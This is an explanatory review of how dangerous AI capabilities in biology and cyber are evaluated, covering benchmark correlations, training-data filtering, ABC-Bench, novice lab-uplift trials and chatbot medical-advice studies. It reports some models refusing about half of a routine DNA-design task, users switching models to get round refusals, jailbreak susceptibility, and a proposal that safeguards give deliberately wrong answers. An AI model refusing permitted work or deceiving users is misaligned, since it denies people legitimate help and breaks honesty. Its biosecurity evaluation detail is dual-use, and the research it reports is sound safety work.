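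## Whether skill at harmless expert work predicts skill at harmful work

An evaluator who compares harmful work with harmless work has to assume that skill at one predicts skill at the other, even with a perfect record of which tasks the model refused. If models that are good at ordinary molecular biology are usually about as good at the dangerous kind, a model that does well at one and badly at the other needs explaining. But the harmless score can't predict skill at harmful work if the two vary independently.

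Across models, general ability predicts scores on written tests of hazardous knowledge quite well, but there is much less evidence about practical tasks. The prediction can also fail if developers leave dangerous material out of a model's training data.

### Correlations across models

To test the assumption, researchers give many models both kinds of test and check whether the same models do well on both. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, did this with chat models. They collected the models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, common sense and medical exam questions, and rescaled each benchmark to have the same mean and spread. They then found the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component:

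capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂.

Each z is a model's rescaled score on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight. The resulting single number captured 70.8% of the variation in the scores.

Ren and colleagues ranked the models by this score and again by their accuracy on WMDP. The two rankings correlated at 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity. The published figures are negative because they count high accuracy as low safety. For comparison, scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT correlate at about 0.815. So the WMDP chemistry scores that Bowen and colleagues used as a stand-in for dangerous capability largely reflect general ability.

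More capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to trick with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Correlations between jailbreak resistance and the capabilities score ranged from −0.28 to −0.43. This fits the view that hazardous knowledge comes with general ability, while safeguards have to be added separately.

The WMDP correlations probably overstate how well an evaluator could forecast dangerous skill today. Several of the 12 benchmarks are multiple-choice tests like WMDP, so a model that is good at the format scores higher on both. The models also differed much more than the leading models of a given year do. The smallest had half a billion parameters and some had more than a hundred times as many, and almost any two tests will correlate across such a range.

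Two unrelated skills can also be correlated because newer models tend to be better at everything, so both skills rise if developers improve them over the same years. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard and found that a single factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation they shared. This factor closely tracked the models' release dates. Adjusting for the dates lowered its share to 59.6%, though the sample was too small to show that this drop was more than chance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75%, similar to Zhu's unadjusted figure, but its data come from the same leaderboard operator.

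Zhu also hid each of the 12 benchmarks in turn and predicted models' scores on it from their scores on the other 11. For four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or the use of tools, the average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation. That is a good forecast, but its typical error was almost half a standard deviation. If models' scores on a test had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the forecast would typically miss by about 7, so an evaluator could not treat a 7-point shortfall as suspicious. None of the benchmarks measured hazardous skill, so the error in forecasting it could be larger.

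Correlations based on only a few models are especially unreliable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for agents, found a rank correlation of −0.64 between two benchmarks across seven models, but +0.02 across 18. The 95% confidence interval for the seven-model result runs from about −0.94 to +0.22, which includes zero. Many of the more realistic tests of dangerous skill have results for fewer than seven models. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, point out that we rarely know how one developer's model performs on another developer's private biology tests.

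### Models that fall below the line

If an evaluator has enough models, the next step is to plot their harmful scores against their harmless ones and fit a line:

expected harmful score = a + b × harmless score.

Suppose a model scores 70% on the harmless tasks, and the line predicts it will score 46% on the harmful ones, but it scores 20%. If most models lie within 8 points of the line, this model's 26-point shortfall needs an explanation.

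If a model does worse on harmful tasks than its score on harmless ones predicts, the cause may be refusals, removed knowledge or weak elicitation, as with any failure. The harmful tasks may also require a skill that the harmless ones don't test. Or the harmless score may be too high because the developer trained the model on material that resembled public benchmarks.

The line can be too low if every developer's safeguards block about the same share of harmful tasks, because all the scores drop and no single model stands out. It should therefore be based on models without safeguards, or at least on models that rarely refuse the tasks in question.

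Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, performed significantly below the latest leading models on preliminary cyber tests, according to a joint assessment by the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards did not block the tasks, so refusal can't explain the result. The article suggests that the cause may be distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Perhaps such training passes on common skills better than rare ones. But a model that is weaker in general should also be weaker at cyber tasks, so Kimi K3 is unusually weak at them only if its cyber scores are lower than its general scores would predict.

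### Knowledge left out of the training data

A developer can deliberately make a model worse at harmful work than its skill at harmless expert work would suggest. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, with the same design but different training text. For the filtered models, they removed documents that contained terms associated with hazardous biology. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage.

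The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology, but much worse on WMDP's biology questions. They did no better than chance on a version of those questions that scored each possible answer separately, so that the models couldn't compare the options.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed only the training data. It also confirms that a model's lack of knowledge can work as a safeguard without any refusals.

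O'Brien and colleagues also found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, far above chance. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Some of the correlation between WMDP and general ability may come from this test-taking skill.

O'Brien and colleagues' most useful experiment for diagnosing a failure compared closed-book and open-book questions. They wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and asked each with and without the abstract. The models trained on filtered data did well when they had the abstract, so they lacked the facts but could still use them when given them. An evaluator who gives a failing model the relevant harmless background can learn whether it lacks knowledge or the ability to apply it. The result also means that filtering offers less protection when a model can search the web,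 although O'Brien and colleagues note that in such cases a person could search directly.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data while trying to preserve biology. Their largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions but showed no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. People who have studied medicine have nearly always studied biology too, but a model has both kinds of knowledge only if its training data covered both.

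The effect grew with model size. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. However, both this model and the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* are thought to be far smaller than leading models.

Real filters are unlikely to separate harmful knowledge from harmless knowledge so neatly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a trade-off in which developers either leave some dangerous content in or remove data that is useful for other purposes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. A broad filter could also lower a model's scores on closely matched harmless biology tasks. The model would then fail both the harmful and the harmless tasks,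 and an evaluator would probably conclude that it was bad at biology.

Outsiders often can't tell whether filtering the training data caused a model's low score. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering hazardous material, but none had given precise details. Even when a model's filter is public, there may be no unfiltered version to compare it with. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes from its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter.

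### ABC-Bench and its dual-use task

*ABC-Bench* allows a more practical comparison because it tests agents on three related tasks that differ in how dangerous they are. In the first, the agent designs DNA fragments that a supplier could make and a laboratory could assemble. In the second, it writes code for a robot that measures and mixes liquids. Both tasks are routine in research, though they could also serve a harmful project. The third is plainly dual-use, since it tests whether an agent could evade the screening of DNA orders.

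SecureBio ran eight models ten times on each task and gave partial credit. Between 9 and 13 biologists with programming experience attempted each task without AI, for a total of 175 hours. The scores run from 0 to 1 and leave out refused attempts:

| | Fragment design | Laboratory robot | Screening evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71 (52% refused) | 0.93 | No score (about 90% refused) |
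| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 (50% refused) | 1.00 | No score (all refused) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 (58% refused) | 0.90 | No score (all refused) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 (28% refused) | 0.73 (10% refused) | No score (all refused) |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Human experts (average) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Four models hardly refused any tasks, so refusals can't explain why their average score fell from 0.85 on fragment design to 0.70 on the robot task and 0.55 on screening evasion.

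*ABC-Bench* attributes the weaker results on screening evasion to the lack of a published method. Models can learn and apply the public protocols and documentation that exist for fragment design and robot programming. Without these, a model has to combine what it knows in a new way, which the researchers think models are worse at. If they are right, harmless work with a well-known method is a poor baseline for harmful work without one, and evaluators should use an equally unfamiliar harmless problem instead.

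But screening evasion, the dual-use task, may simply be harder. A solution has to meet the requirements of fragment design and several others, so we would expect lower scores even if someone had published a method. The experts also scored lower on it than on fragment design. Measured by the ratio of average scores, the four models' advantage over the experts was almost the same on both tasks, at 2.6 times the experts' average on fragment design and 2.5 times on screening evasion.

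Averages don't show how much the experts varied. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.39 on screening evasion, well above the experts' average of 0.22, but this was only the 54th percentile, so about six of the 13 experts did as well or better. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes screening evasion as the task on which people were most competitive, and coding as the one on which experts most consistently fell behind. Biologists would normally design fragments with dedicated software or by hand, so the harmless tasks probably understate what biologists can do.

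For the four models, the forecast also depends heavily on which harmless task is used. Their rankings on the robot task and on screening evasion are similar, with a correlation of 0.8. For fragment design the correlation is −0.2, because Claude Sonnet 4 came first on that task and last on screening evasion. Four models are too few for either figure to be reliable, since random rankings would produce a correlation of at least 0.8 one time in six. Even the two routine tasks produce quite different rankings of the eight models (a correlation of about −0.35), though refusals and near-perfect scores make that comparison rough.

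SecureBio also checked whether the robot scores from simulation predicted results in a real laboratory. An older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, wrote the code, and a human assistant loaded it and passed back any error messages. All three attempts assembled the DNA correctly, a better record than the model had in simulation. The researchers suspect that the model often failed to check its work in simulation.

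### Comparisons with experts and what they omit

Other tests compare models with experts on written questions about laboratory work. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about practical problems in virology labs, many of them with images. Experts with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by some of the test's creators, reports that GPT-4o outperformed 53% of the experts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 75% and OpenAI's o3 95%. Newer models have since replaced all three.

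The commentary also gives results for more general tests. ProtocolQA contains questions about errors in ordinary biology protocols, and BioLP-bench tests troubleshooting of common laboratory protocols.

| Test | Model | Model's score | Experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | o1 | about 87% | 60% |
| ProtocolQA | o3 | 78% | 79% |
| BioLP-bench | o4-mini | 34% | 38% |

Compared with experts, the models did better on the tests closer to harm than on the general ones. Someone who saw o3 match experts on ProtocolQA would not have predicted that it would outscore 95% of virologists on VCT. Part of the difference may come from the experts, since each test had its own group and a hard test can make any group look weak. The virologists averaged 22.1% on VCT, so a model can outscore most of them and still get many questions wrong.

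The commentary treats VCT as a reasonable proxy for useful ability in virology and concludes that public models raise the risk of a biological attack by orders of magnitude. That conclusion holds only if people can turn good answers into working experiments. Ho and Berg are more cautious. They consider VCT much more informative than WMDP, whose questions they compare to a science quiz, or LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests that includes ProtocolQA. ProtocolQA asks models to find errors that its designers added to public protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct version.

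Ho and Berg find a low score on such tests reassuring and a high one "highly ambiguous", and Anthropic takes a similar view of its questions on harmless organisms. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) makes the same distinction, because a model may know the facts and still be unable to combine them into the steps of a project. The open-book results in *Deep Ignorance* weaken the case for finding low scores reassuring, because a model that does poorly on a closed-book test may still be able to help if it can look up what it doesn't know.

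Ho and Berg identify two obstacles that the written tests mostly leave out: manual skill learned through practice, and access to laboratories and equipment. They doubt that either is decisive, since expert virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above other obstacles, and quite a lot of people already have access to laboratories. They conclude that the tests are not strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but do not rule it out. They therefore thought Anthropic was largely justified in tightening its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

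Written tests of general laboratory skill leave out the same practical obstacles as written tests of harmful work. Scores on the two can therefore correlate strongly even if neither predicts performance in a real laboratory.

### Cybersecurity and software engineering

*The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025), a talk by a SecureBio researcher, claims that trends in other fields "seem to be lining up with bio". Cybersecurity offers a clearer test of what matching trends can show, because evaluators have measured progress in cybersecurity and in ordinary software work in the same units.

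The unit is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a success rate of 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a cyber horizon of 16 minutes under the institute's standard limits. If horizons grow exponentially, then:

horizon after t months = starting horizon × 2^(t/T),

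where T is the doubling time. In November 2025 AISI estimated T at 8 months for cyber tasks, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. It then applied a similar method to data on software engineering from METR, a research non-profit, and got 4.2 months. Over a year, a doubling time of 4.7 months multiplies the horizon by about 5.9, and one of 4.2 months by about 7.2.

These two rates may not really differ. Leaving out any single model gave a cyber estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than the cyber trend predicted, but AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend. Both models succeeded at nearly all the longest tasks, and only six tasks took experts eight hours or more.

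AI performance can improve at similar rates on two kinds of task and still be much better on one of them. Suppose AI models can manage 16-minute cyber tasks and two-hour software tasks, and both time horizons double every 4.2 months. A year later the horizons will be about two hours and fourteen and a half hours, so the software horizon will still be seven and a half times as long. The trend lines also follow only the most capable models at each date, so they do not show whether a particular model that is good at software is equally good at cyberattacks.

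Software engineering also differs from cyber work. AISI describes it as "related to cyber, but broader". AISI's cyber tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in self-contained systems, and it warns that they cover only some of the skills a real attack needs. Its longer tests use simulated company networks with no active defenders. Neither kind of test measures how well a model would perform against people trying to stop it.

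According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, recent open models, whose weights anyone can download, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. The gap in biology may be different, because a developer can filter virology out of the training data with little effect on programming, while cyber skill depends heavily on the same knowledge of code that makes a model useful to programmers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes research on more than 30 leading systems, in fields that include cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. If AISI has tested enough of those systems in more than one field, it could check directly whether models that lag in one also lag in the others.

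## What trials of beginners show about where failures arise

Written tests of AI models don't measure whether a person can act on the answers. In summer 2025 the research non-profit Active Site tested this with 153 beginners, who spent eight weeks in a laboratory on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use leading AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Although the models' safety classifiers were off, the group with models was no more likely to complete the main tasks.

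Sceptics can cite this as evidence that models do not yet help with hard practical work. But how long that stays true depends on why people failed. If the cause was bad advice from the models, newer models may do better, whereas poor technique at the bench would be harder for a model to fix. When researchers re-examined the trial's records in November 2026, they found that bad advice had played a larger part than the original results suggested.

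### How the trial worked

Most participants in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI models before an independent statistician split them into groups.

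The study had five tasks, three of which the researchers called the core: keeping human cells alive in culture, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The other two were a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and an exercise in measuring RNA. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to find a protocol themselves and pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. Unlike in the Los Alamos pilot, no expert helped anyone who got stuck.

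The researchers blocked the internet group's access to AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. Four of the group's 76 members admitted using one anyway, but leaving them out did not change any conclusion. Scientists who did not know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard.

These proxy tasks leave out much of a real project. The laboratory supplied the equipment and materials. For safety, the tasks did not build on one another biologically, so nobody carried a project from start to finish.

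### Whether the models still refused

With their classifiers off, the models could still have refused some requests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance* does not describe the models as helpful-only and gives no refusal rate. Parry, Williams and colleagues, who studied forecasts of the trial, write in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that "some relevant models" had their biosecurity safeguards removed. That may only mean that the other models never had such safeguards.

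Refusals probably did not determine the result. The tasks were harmless, and the group with models did better than the internet group at producing a virus, the task a model was most likely to refuse. The researchers describe difficulties with wrong answers, not refusals. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 65,000 over the whole trial, and counting the refusals in the logs would settle the question.

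### Results by task

The success rates below combine figures from the trial paper and Active Site's shorter summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 81.8% | 77.6% |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 15.6% | 18.4% |
| Virus production (core) | 18.2% | 11.8% |
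| RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row shows the main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without models. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture. People with models succeeded about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059), but it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%, P = 0.025). The researchers tested each task separately without adjusting for the number of tests, which weakens this evidence.

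After seeing how few people had finished, they added an analysis that pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that a beginner with AI is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as one without it, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site instead quotes a range of 0.69 to 2.4, which appears to be the same model's estimate for the three core tasks together.

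The researchers divided the four tasks after the warm-up into smaller steps. The group with AI models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, all except the last step of DNA assembly. These results depend on each other, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead carries over. In a statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. So the AI models probably helped people get started, even if few of them finished.

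A lack of manual skill does not by itself explain the pattern of results across tasks. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard for beginners, because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. The models appeared to help with cell culture, but they did not help with DNA assembly, where much of the difficulty lies in planning that a person can do at a computer.

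### Too few successes

The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The actual rates were so low that the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. The researchers calculated that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%. The internet group had five successes and the model group had four. The model group would have needed at least 13 for a significant result.

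The trial is more informative about very large effects. The confidence interval for the main outcome has an upper limit of 2.62. For beginners like these using mid-2025 models, that rules out the fivefold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues gave as an example of uplift that would matter for safety.

### How participants used the models

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to convey in text. However, the ranking may slightly understate how helpful the models were, because people with access to several of them could have split their votes.

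Between the second week and the eighth, people without AI models became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that it had. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the researchers attribute the change to the models rather than to the difficulty of the work.

Using the models more did not clearly help. Neither the amount of text exchanged nor the number of images uploaded predicted success at cell culture, and 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image. In DNA assembly, people with models asked for materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the right ones at about the same rate. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

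### Forecasts made before the result

Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| | Internet only | With models | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
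| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the real success rates, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it is at first. But virologists also expected the smallest relative benefit from AI. Their implied ratio of 1.3 is close to the pooled estimate of 1.42, though this may be luck, since there were only 17 virologists.

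The forecasters also gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the chance that humans would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. They put the risk at 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people with models succeeded and 5% of people without them did. So they treated success at harmless laboratory work as evidence about danger, but a fivefold uplift only roughly doubled their original estimate of 0.3%.

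They did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the group with models was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030.

### Wrong plans before the bench work

Those forecasts assume slow progress, which would make sense if beginners had failed mainly because they lacked practice. Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, checked this for DNA assembly. Before starting the bench work, participants had to select suitable pieces of DNA from a set and choose a method for joining them, a planning problem that a model should be able to solve from text alone.

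Planning went wrong more often than the original data suggested. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and 56 of them requested the correct ones. Only 12 of those 56 finished the task, which suggested that the other 44 had failed at the bench. But many people had requested several pieces of DNA, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues read the laboratory notebooks and found that 27 people had used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four had used the wrong method.

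| People with models who requested materials | Original coding | After reading the notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Had a workable plan | 56 | 29 |
| Failed with an unworkable plan | 4 | 31 |
| Failed despite a workable plan | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

The new coding changes the explanation for most of the failures. Under the original coding, 44 of the 48 people who requested materials and failed had apparently done so because of their laboratory work. Under the new coding, 31 of the 48 started their laboratory work with a plan that could not have worked. The chat transcripts show that the models often gave incorrect advice.

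The 41% is a high estimate of how well beginners do the hands-on part, because the 29 people with a workable plan were not a random sample. Someone who asks a model good questions and notices a wrong answer is probably also more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is high, writing that the rate "could be as high as 41%". Other results from the trial also suggest that the same people tended to succeed at different tasks. In the internet group, at least five of the nine who produced the virus also completed DNA assembly, compared with 18.4% of the whole group. People who did better on a test of non-verbal reasoning were also more likely to succeed at cell culture.

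Using only the last attempt may inflate the figure too. Someone might start with the right plan, make a mistake at the bench, conclude that the plan was wrong and switch to another. The new coding would count this case as a planning failure, although the original problem was technique.

A rough calculation shows how much difference better advice might have made. If all 60 people had gone to the bench with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have finished. That is 32% of the group with models, about 1.8 times the internet group's 18.4%. The real gain would probably have been smaller, since 41% is probably too high for the other 31 people, but the models would still have helped on the one task where they seemed to do harm.

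Bad advice from the models can explain why they brought no benefit on this task, but not why most people without models also failed. Members of the internet group also had to choose the right pieces of DNA, without AI, and slightly more of them finished than in the group with models.

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. They also handle badly written prompts much better, which helps beginners because they often don't know what information to include. The researchers conclude that a new trial could find more uplift. So far, the evidence covers only the models' answers, and a beginner would still have to ask at the right moment, follow the advice and do the bench work.

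### Large gains on computer-based tasks

If planning was much of the problem, models might help beginners more when the whole task is on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested this with models from about the same period as the laboratory trial. Ten people without a science background answered written biology questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer tasks of up to 13 hours, each assigned to use either AI or only the internet.

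Beginners' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with AI, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. The headline figure of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference if read as a ratio of success rates. Even the 3.5-fold increase is far larger than the laboratory trial found.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 27.7% with AI models and 5.1% without, while experts had averaged 22.2%. Beginners with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert results. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the beginners had up to an hour and a half on tests such as this one.

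Beginners using AI often did worse than the models alone. On a test of molecular biology, the beginners scored 25.3% and the models 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 42.2% and 60.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants sometimes trusted the models too little. Trusting them too much is also a risk, since people in the laboratory trial acted on wrong advice.

One exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields. People with AI scored 27.8% on it, and the best model alone scored 21.1%. However, a few participants had found questions from the test online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early.

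In the longer tasks, how much models helped beginners varied greatly by task. In *ABC-Bench*, access to models raised beginners' average score on designing DNA fragments, a harmless task, from 0.17 to 0.78. On evading the screening of DNA orders, a dual-use task, beginners scored zero with or without models. The gain on the harmless task would therefore have been a very poor estimate of the gain on the dual-use one. Only about 15 people attempted each task, and refusals as well as difficulty could have contributed to the zero scores.

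Beginners also did no better with models on a long virology design task, scoring 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. They think this removed much of the help a model would normally provide, which is finding the right source and explaining it.

### How much trouble safeguards caused

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite safeguards. Scale AI, which led the study, repeats the claim as nearly 90% of participants "indicating no meaningful barriers". The figure comes from free-form notes that participants wrote after each task, with optional prompts about getting stuck or finding a model frustrating. An AI model then searched the notes for signs of trouble, and the 89.6% are the participants whose notes showed none. Nobody asked participants directly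 whether safeguards had got in their way, so some of them may have had trouble and not mentioned it.

The coding is doubtful because the automatic coder applied the label "LLM refusal" to 22.1% of participants in the internet-only condition, who had no model that could refuse, compared with 24.7% of participants with AI. Either the label covers something else or the coder made many mistakes.

Some safeguards were active. When the researchers gave four models the long virology design task without a human user, two refused most or all of the prompts. But participants had access to several models, so a person who met a refusal could switch to one that answered. Protection in such a setting depends on the most permissive model available, and a strict provider can do little about that. Many of the other questions were about ordinary biology, which safeguards have little reason to block.

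Zhang and colleagues propose giving users plausible but wrong answers to dangerous requests, because people recognise a refusal and look for a way around it. They did not test the idea, though the laboratory trial shows that wrong advice can waste weeks of a beginner's time. Such a safeguard would also make failures much harder to interpret, because an evaluator could not tell a deliberately wrong answer from a mistake and would probably record both as a lack of skill.

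### What the laboratory result says about safeguards

The laboratory trial shows that beginners can fail in large numbers even when safeguards do little to block them. If a similar group failed at a dangerous task with a fully protected model from 2025, this would not show that the safeguards had stopped them, because most would probably have failed anyway.

The trial does not show that safeguards were unnecessary. It provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can often recognise bad advice. Nine of the 153 beginners also completed all three core tasks, five of them without AI. They had a working laboratory and all the materials, but their success shows that inexperienced people can sometimes do this work even without a model's help.

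To measure the effect of safeguards, a trial would need a third group that used the same models with the safeguards on. On harmless tasks, the difference between the two AI groups would show how much safeguards hinder legitimate users. The safeguards' effect on dangerous work would still need a separate test.

### How long the result will hold

Newer models have since replaced those tested in the trial. Participants gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final weeks. In a post for METR, a co-author of the trial writes that four new frontier models appeared during the study. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, so they can't run an eight-week trial each time. The co-author proposes running trials about every six months to check whether the quicker written tests still predict what people can do.

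The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. It also took four people more than a year of work, and the author thinks staff with the right skills are harder to find than money.

The same post warns that trials may underestimate what models can do in practice. A trial measures the model and the user's skill with it together, and people may need longer than eight weeks to learn to use a new model well. Other companies may also build tools that make the model easier to use. The reanalysis supports this concern, because the way people asked the model for help was part of what held them back.

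Twice-yearly trials would suit models that a company can still change after release. If a trial finds a problem with an online service, the company can tighten its safeguards, but it can't withdraw a model whose weights people have already downloaded. The author also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows the need for them, since good classifiers probably take months to develop and a company that waited for beginners to start succeeding would be unprotected during that time.

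## What medical advice, clinical research and home repair add as comparisons

Laboratory trials are slow and expensive. Ordinary expert work is much easier to study, because researchers can recruit hundreds of people online to ask a chatbot about a headache, and professionals can grade a model's clinical trial protocol without handling anything dangerous. Safeguards also seldom interfere with such work, so if someone using a model fails, the cause is probably the model, the user or the task rather than a safeguard.

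However, these tasks differ from dangerous laboratory work in many ways, so a result from them applies to that work only if its cause would also be present in the laboratory.

### A trial of medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. The Oxford-led team gave 1,298 adults in the UK up to two of ten written scenarios each. In one, a student suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants played the patient, listed the medical conditions they had considered, and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

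Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. Participants in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
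|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using any of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots, which works out to naming one in somewhat under half of its responses. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. About 43% of all responses chose the right one, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

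The uplift ratio for naming medical conditions was below 1. The synergy ratio proposed by Vaccaro and colleagues, which compares people using a model with either the people or the model alone, whichever does better, was at most 0.36.

### Where the right answers were lost

Refusals can explain little of this, since the same models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the whole scenario. In conversation with participants, they mentioned one in only 65.7% to 73.2% of cases. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts to find out why. The user's first message left out important information in 16 of them, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

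Participants then discarded many of the right answers they did receive. Averaged over the three models, the losses look roughly like this:

right final answers (at most 34.5%) ≈ model mentions the condition (69%) × user keeps it (50%).

The true share that users kept may be even lower, because some of them probably thought of a condition the model never mentioned. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these suggestions were correct. In the participants' final lists, 38.7% of conditions were correct, so participants did hardly better than someone picking at random from the model's suggestions.

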